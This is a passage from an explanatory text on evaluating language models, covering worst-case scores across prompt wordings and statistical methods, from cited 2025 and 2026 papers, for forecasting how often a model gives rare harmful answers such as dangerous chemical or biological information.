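| GPT-5.5 (no reasoning) | 63.7 | 52.2 | 32.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.7 | 50.1 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52.7 | 33.4 | 22.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.7 | 23.6 | 4.0 |

The top three models by mean score rank in reverse order by worst score. Opus's mean score is 13 points higher than Sonnet's, but its worst score is 16 points lower.

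This reversal depends on one odd instruction, "Use no word count except N". Without it, the worst score for Opus would be 59.7, and Sonnet's would still be 40.0. Zhan and colleagues also tested a different set of six wordings, including "Do not use more or fewer than N words", and the worst score was 78.3 for Opus and 41.7 for Sonnet. They warn against treating worst-case scores as a universal ranking, because the scores depend on which variants the tester chose. A developer whose users would never use the odd wording should probably choose Opus.

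### Forecasting the worst of many inputs

A tester can also use a random sample of inputs to estimate how bad the worst response to a much larger set will be. This is useful for rare but serious failures, such as giving instructions for making a poison. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing such an answer, there is a 63% chance that at least one will, but a test of 1,000 queries would almost certainly miss the problem.

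Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each query by estimating the probability $p$ that it produces the harmful behaviour. One way is to run it many times and count. They then convert each probability to a score:

$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a simple pattern. If $Q(n)$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, then for large $n$

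$$\log\frac{1}{n} \approx a\,Q(n) + b$$

Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the sample, and extend it to larger values of $n$.

Suppose that in a sample of 1,000 queries, the riskiest has a probability of $10^{-3}$ and the tenth riskiest $10^{-4}$. To keep the calculation short, we can draw the line through these two points instead of fitting it to all ten. About one query in 1,000 is then as risky as the first, and one in 100 as risky as the second. If we write each probability as $10^{-k}$, a straight line means that every tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $k$ by the same number. Here $k$ falls from 4 to 3, so the number is 0.75:

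| Number of queries | $k$ | Forecast for the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |

If users send 100,000 queries, the riskiest one should have about a 2% chance of producing the harmful answer, which is twenty times the highest probability in the sample.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on older Claude models, using requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all sample sizes, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to the whole sample. If the forecast is 2%, the true probability could therefore easily be 0.5% or 10%. The forecast is an estimate and, unlike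 a certificate, doesn't give a lower bound on safety.

Estimating very small probabilities by repeated sampling takes a lot of computing. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the work in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* by sampling from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. They correct for the alteration by weighting each answer, so one that is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model as from the original counts as a thousandth of an answer. This took a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as plain repetition. They also found that rewording a query, without trying to cause harm, could change its probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the others.

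All these forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the sample. Jones and colleagues state this assumption but didn't test what happens when it fails. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains models so that forecasts of their worst case become more accurate. But it splits each set of training tasks at random into a small sample and a simulated deployment, so the two parts differ in size but not in the kind of task.

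Searching for failures does not require a representative sample. However, Jones and colleagues point out that a search may find failures too rare to ever occur in use and miss others.

The company in Singapore could base a forecast about local users on a sample of those users' questions, but not on a sample of standard English questions. It wouldn't need labels to detect some failures, because a program can recognise instructions for making a poison without knowing the correct answer to the query. To recognise ordinary wrong answers, it would need labels, which it lacks.
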